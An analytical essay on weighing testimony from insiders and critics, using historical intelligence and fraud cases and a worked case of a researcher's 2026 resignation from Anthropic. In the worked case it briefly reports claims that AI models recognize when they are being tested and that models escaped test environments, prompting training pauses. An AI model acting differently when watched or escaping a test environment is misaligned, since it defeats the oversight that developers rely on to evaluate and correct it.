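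In this table, a witness with a grievance is more than three times as likely to make a false claim, but their account still doubles the reader's belief. An aggrieved witness with a document is more convincing than a neutral witness without one.

A grievance can also make a true report more likely, since an employee who has already fallen out with her manager has less to lose by reporting him. If the grievance raised the chance of a true report from 30 to 50 percent, the probability that the aggrieved tester's undocumented claim is true would be 56 percent instead of 43.

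Ignoring an account entirely because its author is bitter, as some scholars did with former members of religious movements, assumes that the author would have been just as likely to make the claim if it were false (a likelihood ratio of 1). That assumption is hard to defend when the claim is about a named test on a given date.

Even a ratio of 1 only returns the reader to 20 percent. When a critic turns out to have a motive, people often mistakenly drop their estimate to zero, as if the discovery had cleared the company.

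### Believing too readily

Well-known mistakes can show how people misjudge a source but not how often, because the cases with dramatic endings are the ones people remember.

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. American agencies knew him by the code name Curveball. Like the specific witness in the example, he said he had worked on the project himself and gave detailed technical descriptions. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented his story to the United Nations in February 2003, about six weeks before the invasion. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made it up.

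In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure. The CIA had relied on reports that Germany passed on and did not question al-Janabi directly until 2004. Some of its officers had doubted him before Powell's speech. Aerial images showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks used, but analysts thought the Iraqis might have disguised the site. Because they then expected to see a wall whether he was honest or lying, it no longer counted against him.

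A detailed account is less likely to be false only if the speaker expects someone to check the details. Al-Janabi could describe equipment at length because nobody who could have spotted a false description was in a position to question him. A reader who puts the chance that an account is false at 3 percent because it sounds precise is assuming a check that may not have happened.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had the access he claimed. He had been testing LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, for hateful language. In June 2022 he told *The Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient, or capable of feeling, and he published conversations in which it produced sentences about a fear of being turned off. Google said its specialists had reviewed his evidence and found that it didn't support his claim. The company fired him in July.

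Lemoine had access to LaMDA's output, but LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people describing their fears. It would probably have produced such sentences whether or not it felt anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, and the conversations should barely change a reader's view of LaMDA. Lemoine also said that his belief rested on his religious convictions. Losing his job, like Kokotajlo's risk to his shares, is evidence only of sincerity. News stories that introduced him as a Google engineer made his opinion look like a disclosure of inside information.

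The Q* reports are a more mixed case. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had earlier written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Unnamed sources connected the letter with Q*, a project that could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. A source then told The Verge that the board had never received one, and OpenAI later said that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not safety concerns.

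OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and the project was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", and Reuters later linked Q* to the work behind OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The reports had combined several claims that needed to be judged separately. A reader might have thought it 90 percent likely that the project existed, 60 percent likely that there was a letter if the project existed, and 20 percent likely that the letter led to the dismissal if there was a letter. The probability of the whole story would then be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 11 percent. Confirmation that Q* existed gave little support to the other two claims, and the doubts about the letter were no reason to think that OpenAI had made no progress.

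### Markopolos and the SEC

Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about Bernard Madoff in 2000, 2001 and 2005. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008. The trustee who liquidated his firm estimated that investors had lost at least $21.2 billion.

The 2005 report on Madoff listed about 30 warning signs, but several SEC investigators judged its author instead of the evidence. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes their emails. One had "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst", and another wrote that "the author's motives are to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". The enforcement staff also objected that he was neither an insider nor an investor, according to an internal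 report quoted by Benefits Canada.

SEC staff gave Markopolos's motive too much weight, and they also got it wrong. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, explained why at a 2009 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Markopolos had offered two theories about Madoff. He called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and thought front running (trading ahead of customers' orders) was unlikely. Only front running could have earned him a reward, so if he had cared mainly about money, he would have pressed that theory.

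Harry Markopolos's lack of inside access mattered little, because his case against Madoff didn't depend on it. Beri and Baker count him as one of only two certain outsiders among their 30 whistleblowers. He argued that Madoff's returns were impossibly steady and that the trading volume Madoff described was unrealistic, and anyone who understood options could check that reasoning. Several private firms noticed the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

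The SEC's Boston office understood the report, was impressed by it, and took unusual care to pass it to New York, where Madoff worked. The New York office gave most of the investigation to a lawyer who was recently out of law school and had never led one. A reader who can't follow the substance of a complaint is probably more tempted to judge it by who made it.

The SEC could easily have settled the matter by checking the trade records kept by independent clearing organizations, because Madoff was not making the trades he reported. In an earlier examination, prompted by a complaint from someone other than Markopolos, SEC staff had drafted a letter asking for such data but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) also reports that the staff who investigated Markopolos's 2005 report turned down his offers of further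 evidence.

The failed checks then misled other people. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. One sophisticated hedge fund investor told Kotz that he had seen Markopolos's complaint, assumed the SEC would have looked into it, and so had been certain there was no Ponzi scheme. An official inquiry that finds nothing is good evidence of innocence only if it would probably have caught a guilty firm.

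### Nosenko and Heuer's five paths

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in early 1964. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had not recruited Oswald. Some CIA officers believed Moscow had sent Nosenko to deceive them. The CIA confined him for more than three years, for much of that time in a small concrete cell it had built for him. In 1968 a CIA security review accepted him as genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, his first CIA case officer, was still arguing against the review's conclusion in a 2007 book.

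Richards Heuer, a CIA officer known for his work on how analysts reason, studied the dispute in his 1987 essay "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment". He concluded that Nosenko was genuine. He described five ways people had tried to decide the question, each of which could mislead a careful person when used alone.

| Path | Question it asks | How it could mislead in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did Moscow have a reason to deceive? | Moscow wanted to deny any link with Oswald, but it would have wanted that whether Nosenko was false or genuine |
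| Anomalies | Does his story contain contradictions? | He had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow, but genuine defectors also lie to seem more valuable |
| Litmus test | Does he agree with a source already trusted? | Some officers trusted Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier defector who had predicted that Moscow would send false ones after him |
| Cost accounting | Did he reveal more than Moscow would sacrifice? | He helped the Americans find microphones in their Moscow embassy, but a believer in a large enough plot could call any loss worthwhile |
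| Prediction | Do later events fit the theory? | The plot implied a Soviet spy high in the CIA; searches found none, but that took years, and believers could say the spy was well hidden |

The errors about motive and anomalies both come from testing the evidence against only one explanation. Nosenko's critics asked how well the evidence fitted a plot, but not how well it fitted a genuine defector who was frightened and wanted the CIA to take him. Suppose that 80 percent of false defectors tell stories with contradictions in them, and that 70 percent of genuine ones do too. Finding a contradiction should then raise a 50 percent suspicion that a defector is false to only about 53 percent. Readers who find a mistake in a former employee's post about an AI company likewise need to consider how many honest posts contain one.

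The litmus test fails if the standard is wrong. At an AI company, the trusted source might be a spokesperson or a famous earlier critic, and a new witness who disagrees with that source will look unreliable. Cost accounting resembles the costly signals discussed earlier, and it also requires a limit on what the other side would sacrifice. Prediction is the most demanding of the five if people write down beforehand what would change their minds.

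The doubts about Nosenko also hurt the CIA's other work. A study that the CIA (2019) declassified describes an April 1966 letter in which Leonard McCoy warned of the "morbid effect" of the case on intelligence collection against the Soviet Union. In 1968 the agency's inspector general found that the division responsible had become preoccupied with Nosenko and gained a reputation for "excessive pessimism".

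People who judge a source also have interests. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position in the Nosenko affair would stop his advancement in operations, and he considered retiring before he moved to analysis. A manager at an AI company who has to decide whether to believe an accusation against a colleague may have similar worries.

### How much belief an action needs

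Readers can act on an account without first deciding whether it is true. They only need to believe it enough to justify the particular action, and how much is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong.

Suppose the harm from an uncaught violation is 20 times the burden of an inquiry, and the inquiry always catches a violation in time. The harm it prevents on average outweighs its burden when the chance of a violation is above 1 in 20, or 5 percent. If the inquiry would catch only half of all violations, the threshold doubles to 10 percent.

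A public accusation needs a different calculation. Suppose accusing an innocent company does 30 units of harm, because it damages people who did nothing wrong, and failing to accuse a guilty one does 10. If *p* is the probability that the company is guilty, accusing is better when 10 × *p* is greater than 30 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 75 percent. A fine or a ban might require an even higher probability.

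With these figures, the alarmed account (27 percent) justifies an inquiry but falls far short of justifying an accusation. The specific account (71 percent) falls slightly short of justifying an accusation, and the account from the aggrieved tester with a document (88 percent) is strong enough to justify one. An editor could reasonably assign a reporter to the story at 27 percent and refuse to print the charge at 71 percent.

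The starting belief of 20 percent was already above the threshold for an inquiry, and so was the 6 percent that remained after silence. If inquiries take few resources and violations do serious harm, somebody should be checking AI companies routinely, whether or not anyone complains. But investigators can't look at everything. Kotz told the Senate that the SEC received thousands of tips a year. When there are more leads than investigators can follow, each inquiry also means missing what the same people would have found elsewhere, and accounts are useful mainly for deciding where to look first.

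The threshold for checking Markopolos's tip was tiny. If requesting and reading the trading records had cost $100,000, and stopping Madoff in 2005 had saved investors only $1 billion, the request would have been worthwhile even at a 1 in 10,000 chance that Markopolos was right. The investigators could have thought him greedy and probably mistaken and still had good reason to request the records.

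In the other two intelligence cases, officials made the opposite mistake by taking drastic action on evidence that justified only further questions. Doubts about Nosenko's telegram justified checking his story but not locking him up. Al-Janabi's reports were worth investigating, but Powell used them to argue for a war.

Readers should also change their belief by the right amount after an inquiry. Suppose the inquiry catches half of all violations and never accuses an innocent company. If it clears the company after the specific account has raised belief to 71 percent, belief should fall to 56 percent, still far above where it began. When an AI company reports that an internal review found no problems, outsiders learn little until they know what the reviewers could see and whether they questioned the person who complained.

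### Leaning toward belief or toward doubt

People who lean toward believing departing staff can argue that dismissing a true claim is worse than crediting a false one. A missed violation in the testing of a dangerous model might do irreversible harm to many people, while a needless inquiry wastes some weeks of work. The company also holds the records, so it can often refute a false claim about a skipped test by showing the results to an auditor, but a former employee who had to leave her files behind can't prove that a test was skipped.

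How people treat one witness also affects the next. Kotz found that financial professionals who distrusted Madoff were nervous about coming forward. Even after his report left their names out, some called to make sure nobody could identify them. A person who watches the public call a colleague bitter or greedy will probably expect the same treatment.

The best argument for leaning toward doubt is also about later witnesses. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, British Prime Minister David Cameron asked Parliament to support military action in principle. He acknowledged that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. United Nations inspectors later confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Many members of Parliament had other reasons to vote against him, but false intelligence about Iraq's weapons had made true reports about Syria's harder to act on.

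By Bayes' rule, if the chance of a false claim about skipped tests rises from 3 to 10 percent, the next honest tester's evidence will leave readers 43 percent confident that she is right, when the same evidence would once have left them 71 percent confident. Other people's false alarms therefore harm both her and those who would have benefited from her warning.

False accusations can also weaken safety inside a company. If critics blame a company whether or not it keeps its promises, its managers have less reason to keep them, and staff who argue for an extra week of testing lose one of their best arguments.

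These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for belief is strongest when deciding whether to investigate, and the case for doubt is strongest when deciding whether to accuse. Investigating on weak evidence causes few of the harms of a false alarm if it is done quietly. A reporter who asks a company for its test records and finds them in order does almost no harm to the next witness, but one who publishes the charge first and then withdraws it makes that witness harder to believe.

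## A worked case: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's account of his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the most widely read by anyone leaving an AI company so far. It is also a good test case because he posted his reasons in full, answered questions about his shares and his time at the company, and drew replies from colleagues who still worked there.

### The resignation and the replies

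On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, published seven posts on X. The journalist Revkin (2026) reprinted them in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that he had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

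The main responses came within a week.

- **By 9 September:** Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.
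- **9 September:** Coxon gave Axios an interview, which Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that evening. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.
- **By 13 September:** Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." These answers come from a blogger's roundup, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

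### What kind of claims he made

In the clearest firsthand observation in his posts, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". His statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a report of his colleagues' beliefs.

Coxon's explanation of why people at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building AI is partly a colleague's report and partly his own inference about what they think. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

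Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgement, and he named no skipped test or rushed release to support it. His claim that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" is a forecast.

The interview the next day bears more directly on safety commitments. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it might in future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now recognize when they are being tested, and that staff deal with this every day. Outside researchers with access to the models could check this observation.

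Some of the coverage changed what Coxon had written. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dropped "many" from his remark about OpenAI, so it seemed to describe all the staff. Huamani softened another claim by attributing the fear of AI to "some" people who work on it. The headline on Mills's article called Coxon a whistleblower, although he had reported no specific wrongdoing.

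### His shares and other interests

Coxon told Mills that employees have to stay at Anthropic for six months before any equity vests, and that he left after four. The value of the shares he gave up isn't public, but it may have been large, since Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list on the stock market as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If Coxon had only wanted attention, he could have waited until November, posted the same words and kept the shares.

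Giving up these shares is still a weaker signal than Daniel Kokotajlo's when he left OpenAI. Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned to be free to criticize the company, whereas Coxon would have lost his unvested shares even if he had left silently or for a better job. Coxon's loss shows that he wanted to leave badly enough to give them up, but it doesn't show why. It makes money an unlikely motive for the timing.

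Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he loses money if his criticism damages the company. He could gain if investors moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, or if his talk of superhuman systems persuaded them that the whole industry was worth more. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but this doesn't cover OpenAI's valuation. However, a ban on improving models would probably hurt OpenAI's share price, and he was harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's. The shares therefore make his criticism of OpenAI somewhat more credible, but add little to the credibility of his criticism of Anthropic.

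Skeptics also pointed to signs of a planned launch. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive that quoted him, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo attributes this to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Planning doesn't make a statement false, but it does suggest that Coxon chose his words carefully, so the lack of a specific accusation was probably not an oversight. He may have had none to make, or a confidentiality agreement may have stopped him from making one.

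Other skeptics linked him to fellowships that pay for safety advocacy. According to paddo, the evidence for this was weaker and nobody had answered the claims. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and no public report appears to name a new employer or funder. If an advocacy group had promised him money before he resigned, his verdict on the two companies would deserve less weight, but his report of what colleagues believe would be almost as credible, because some of them have confirmed it themselves.

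Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, at school. The fear itself therefore didn't come from anything he saw at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even so, he spent three years making models more capable, so his old fear does not explain why he quit in September. He told Mills that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the growing pressure to win. He had also just seen the test-environment escapes become public, and his posts cited the attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a warning. Those events may have changed how he remembered his earlier work.

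A former colleague, Will DePue, described Coxon to *The Wall Street Journal* as a "normal researcher". This makes Coxon's alarm a little more informative than the same alarm from someone on a safety team.

### Four months in pretraining

Coxon's "three years" covers his time at both OpenAI and Anthropic. By his own count he spent only four months at Anthropic, which leaves about two years and eight months at OpenAI. A reader who took his posts as an account of three years inside Anthropic would greatly overestimate what he knew about the company.

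Others say Coxon spent even less time at Anthropic. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) repeats a claim by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, that it was about six weeks, though Tenbarge allowed that it might have been a few months. Paddo cites a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Coxon's own figure fits what he said about his shares, since two more months would have brought him to the six he needed. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date.

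If he had exaggerated, that would be a reason to trust him less on other points. But the difference matters little for judging his access, because neither six weeks nor four months is long enough to tell whether Anthropic's safety work was getting better or worse.

Coxon's job limited his view more than his short stay did. A pretraining researcher would seldom hear about a skipped test or an overruled result, so his statement that he saw no compromise on safety is weak evidence that Anthropic made none.

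In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the chance that the company had broken a safety commitment was 27 percent after an alarmed account with no specific accusation. If someone in Coxon's position would have noticed a broken commitment 10 percent of the time, his statement that he saw none should lower that chance only to about 25 percent. The same statement from someone who coordinated every release and would have noticed 80 percent of the time would lower it to about 7 percent.

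Coxon was much better placed to learn what his colleagues feared, because he only had to talk to them. He had also worked at both companies, so he could compare their staff, and he thought people at Anthropic understood the danger better. That makes it harder to treat his posts as a simple attack on the employer he had just left.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger's reply confirmed Coxon's fear but not his date. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure was a minimum, however, and he may think the risk is greater in the earlier or later years. Paddo confused the two periods when summarizing the post, giving Hubinger's figure as a chance of more than 10 percent "this decade".

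Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that the company is not acting responsibly, though Anthropic could be trying hard at something Coxon thinks it shouldn't be doing at all. Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, went further and called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, who credits Lichtenberg. That phrase leaves unclear which claims they accepted.

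The most important sentence in the replies was Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to get one. Coxon could not have established this from his position in pretraining, because another team might have had a plan he had never seen. Hubinger leads the research that such a plan would depend on, so he would almost certainly know if one existed. His statement is better evidence about Anthropic than anything in Coxon's posts, but it is evidence of a broken commitment only if Anthropic had promised to have such a plan by then.

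Marks claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He is well placed to know what other team leaders think but may know less about junior staff, who are often the least willing to speak up. Part of the pattern could therefore come from who talks openly to him.

Marks also gave much the same reason as Coxon for why companies continue, which is that they fear less responsible competitors. He added commercial pressure, which Coxon had not mentioned in his posts. This addition is useful because it makes Anthropic look worse and came from someone who still worked there.

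The three colleagues chose to reply, and employees who disagreed with Coxon had reasons not to. Some may have wanted to avoid a public argument or abuse, and others may have been wary of discussing the company just before a stock market listing. Suppose Anthropic has 100 senior researchers, of whom 30 agree with Coxon. If one in ten of those 30 posts a reply and everyone else keeps quiet, the public sees three endorsements and no objections. It would see the same if 90 of the 100 agreed and one in 30 of them replied. Three replies can show that some senior people hold the belief, but not how many do.

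A survey can be better evidence of how common a belief is. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10 percent. Coxon's posts came four years later, so they can't have influenced the answers. But the survey covered researchers in general, not the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI.

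Paddo makes too much of one reply from OpenAI. He lists its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the people who confirmed Coxon's account, but the statement he quotes is "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." A person could write that while disagreeing with everything Coxon said about OpenAI. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff supported Coxon more clearly by writing, in a personal capacity, that AI companies should slow down.

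### How the companies answered

In its statement about its safeguards, Anthropic compares itself with its competitors. Coxon complained that the whole race is reckless, which could be true even if Anthropic's safeguards were the best in the industry. Readers can't infer much from OpenAI's refusal to comment, since companies often decline to discuss former staff.

Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published the day before the CNN interview, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also had reason to sound sympathetic, because many of his employees share Coxon's fears and he needs them to stay. His words are good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, or at least wants people to think so.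 They don't amount to an admission that Anthropic has acted irresponsibly, because "much more than I disagree" leaves room for him to reject that charge.

### The critics

Two critics argue that the AI industry benefits from talk of extinction. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) thinks such warnings can advertise the technology's power. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

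Serazio's point is a good reason for caution when an executive gives the warning. It fits Coxon badly, because Coxon asked the government to ban improvements to the product, which advertisements rarely do. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan would also do little to sell the product.

Ball's objection is harder to answer because it could be true even if everyone is sincere. If researchers pick up their fear of extinction from one another, their agreement reflects a shared culture and adds little evidence that the danger is real. Coxon came across the idea in a philosopher's book before he joined the industry, though many of his colleagues have probably read the same book.

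Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon failed to tell people what to do. This is fair with respect to ordinary readers, because Coxon addressed his only direct appeal to AI researchers. But the complaint is about how useful his warning was and has no bearing on whether he was right.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was more disturbed by the replies than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong about the timing, which shows that insiders can be certain about what comes next and still be mistaken.

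### What he has said since

On 9 November Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He now had detailed proposals: a limit of 5 percent on the share of AI computing power that goes into training, and an international agency to enforce it by monitoring chips. He said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

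His criticism of the companies had become harsher. In September he had written that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and felt trapped in a race. In November he said that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. That is a claim about executives' private intentions, made two months after he left Anthropic. He may have become franker, reinterpreted what he had seen there, or reacted to public events such as Amodei's essay.

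Some public evidence already supported the charge. Nolan reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the escapes. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Readers can judge that decision without relying on Coxon.

One of his remarks at Stanford should carry almost no weight. Grayson paraphrases him as saying that people connected with a safety research center, and the people who wrote a well-known AI forecast, had privately discussed whether the world would benefit if Anthropic led a coup against the US government. This is hearsay with no named speaker, and people can discuss an idea because it alarms them. Nothing in the remark suggests that anyone at Anthropic had such a plan.

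Coxon also told students that they had about a year to contribute to AI development before self-improving AI took over the work. It will be clear by late 2027 whether he was right, which will be a better test of his judgement than his warning about what AI *could* do by the end of the decade.

### How much weight each claim deserves

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Chief weakness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
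| Senior staff at Anthropic fear that AI could kill everyone | His conversations; public statements by Hubinger and Marks; Amodei's broad agreement | Nobody knows how many staff share the fear | Very strong for some senior staff, weak for the whole company |
| They keep building because they don't trust their rivals | Marks gave the same reason | It leaves out commercial pressure | Strong, but incomplete |
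| Many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes | More than two years there; he still owns its shares | He was judging other people's minds and gave no examples | Moderate |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | The escapes; OpenAI's new training run | He named no standard or event, and Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best | Weak as testimony; readers can judge the public facts themselves |
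| Pressure will make Anthropic cut corners | A plausible argument about incentives | It is a forecast, and he had not seen it happen | Moderate as an argument, weak as evidence |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Colleagues who take the danger seriously | They may share the same sources, and Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period | Enough to take seriously, too little to give a probability |
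| AI companies only pretend to want a slowdown | Continued work on stronger models | It concerns private motives, and he had already left | Weak |

A reader who believed everything would probably have concluded that Anthropic had broken its safety commitments, which Coxon never said. They might also have thought that Coxon had watched Anthropic for three years, that its staff generally expected to die by 2030, and that Hubinger had confirmed the date. Repeating these claims would have made it easy for Anthropic to discredit the parts that were true.

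A reader who dismissed Coxon as a newcomer or a publicity seeker would have made a more serious mistake, because Anthropic's head of alignment science had just said publicly that the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe. That statement didn't depend on how long Coxon had worked there, who had shared his posts or what stock he owned.
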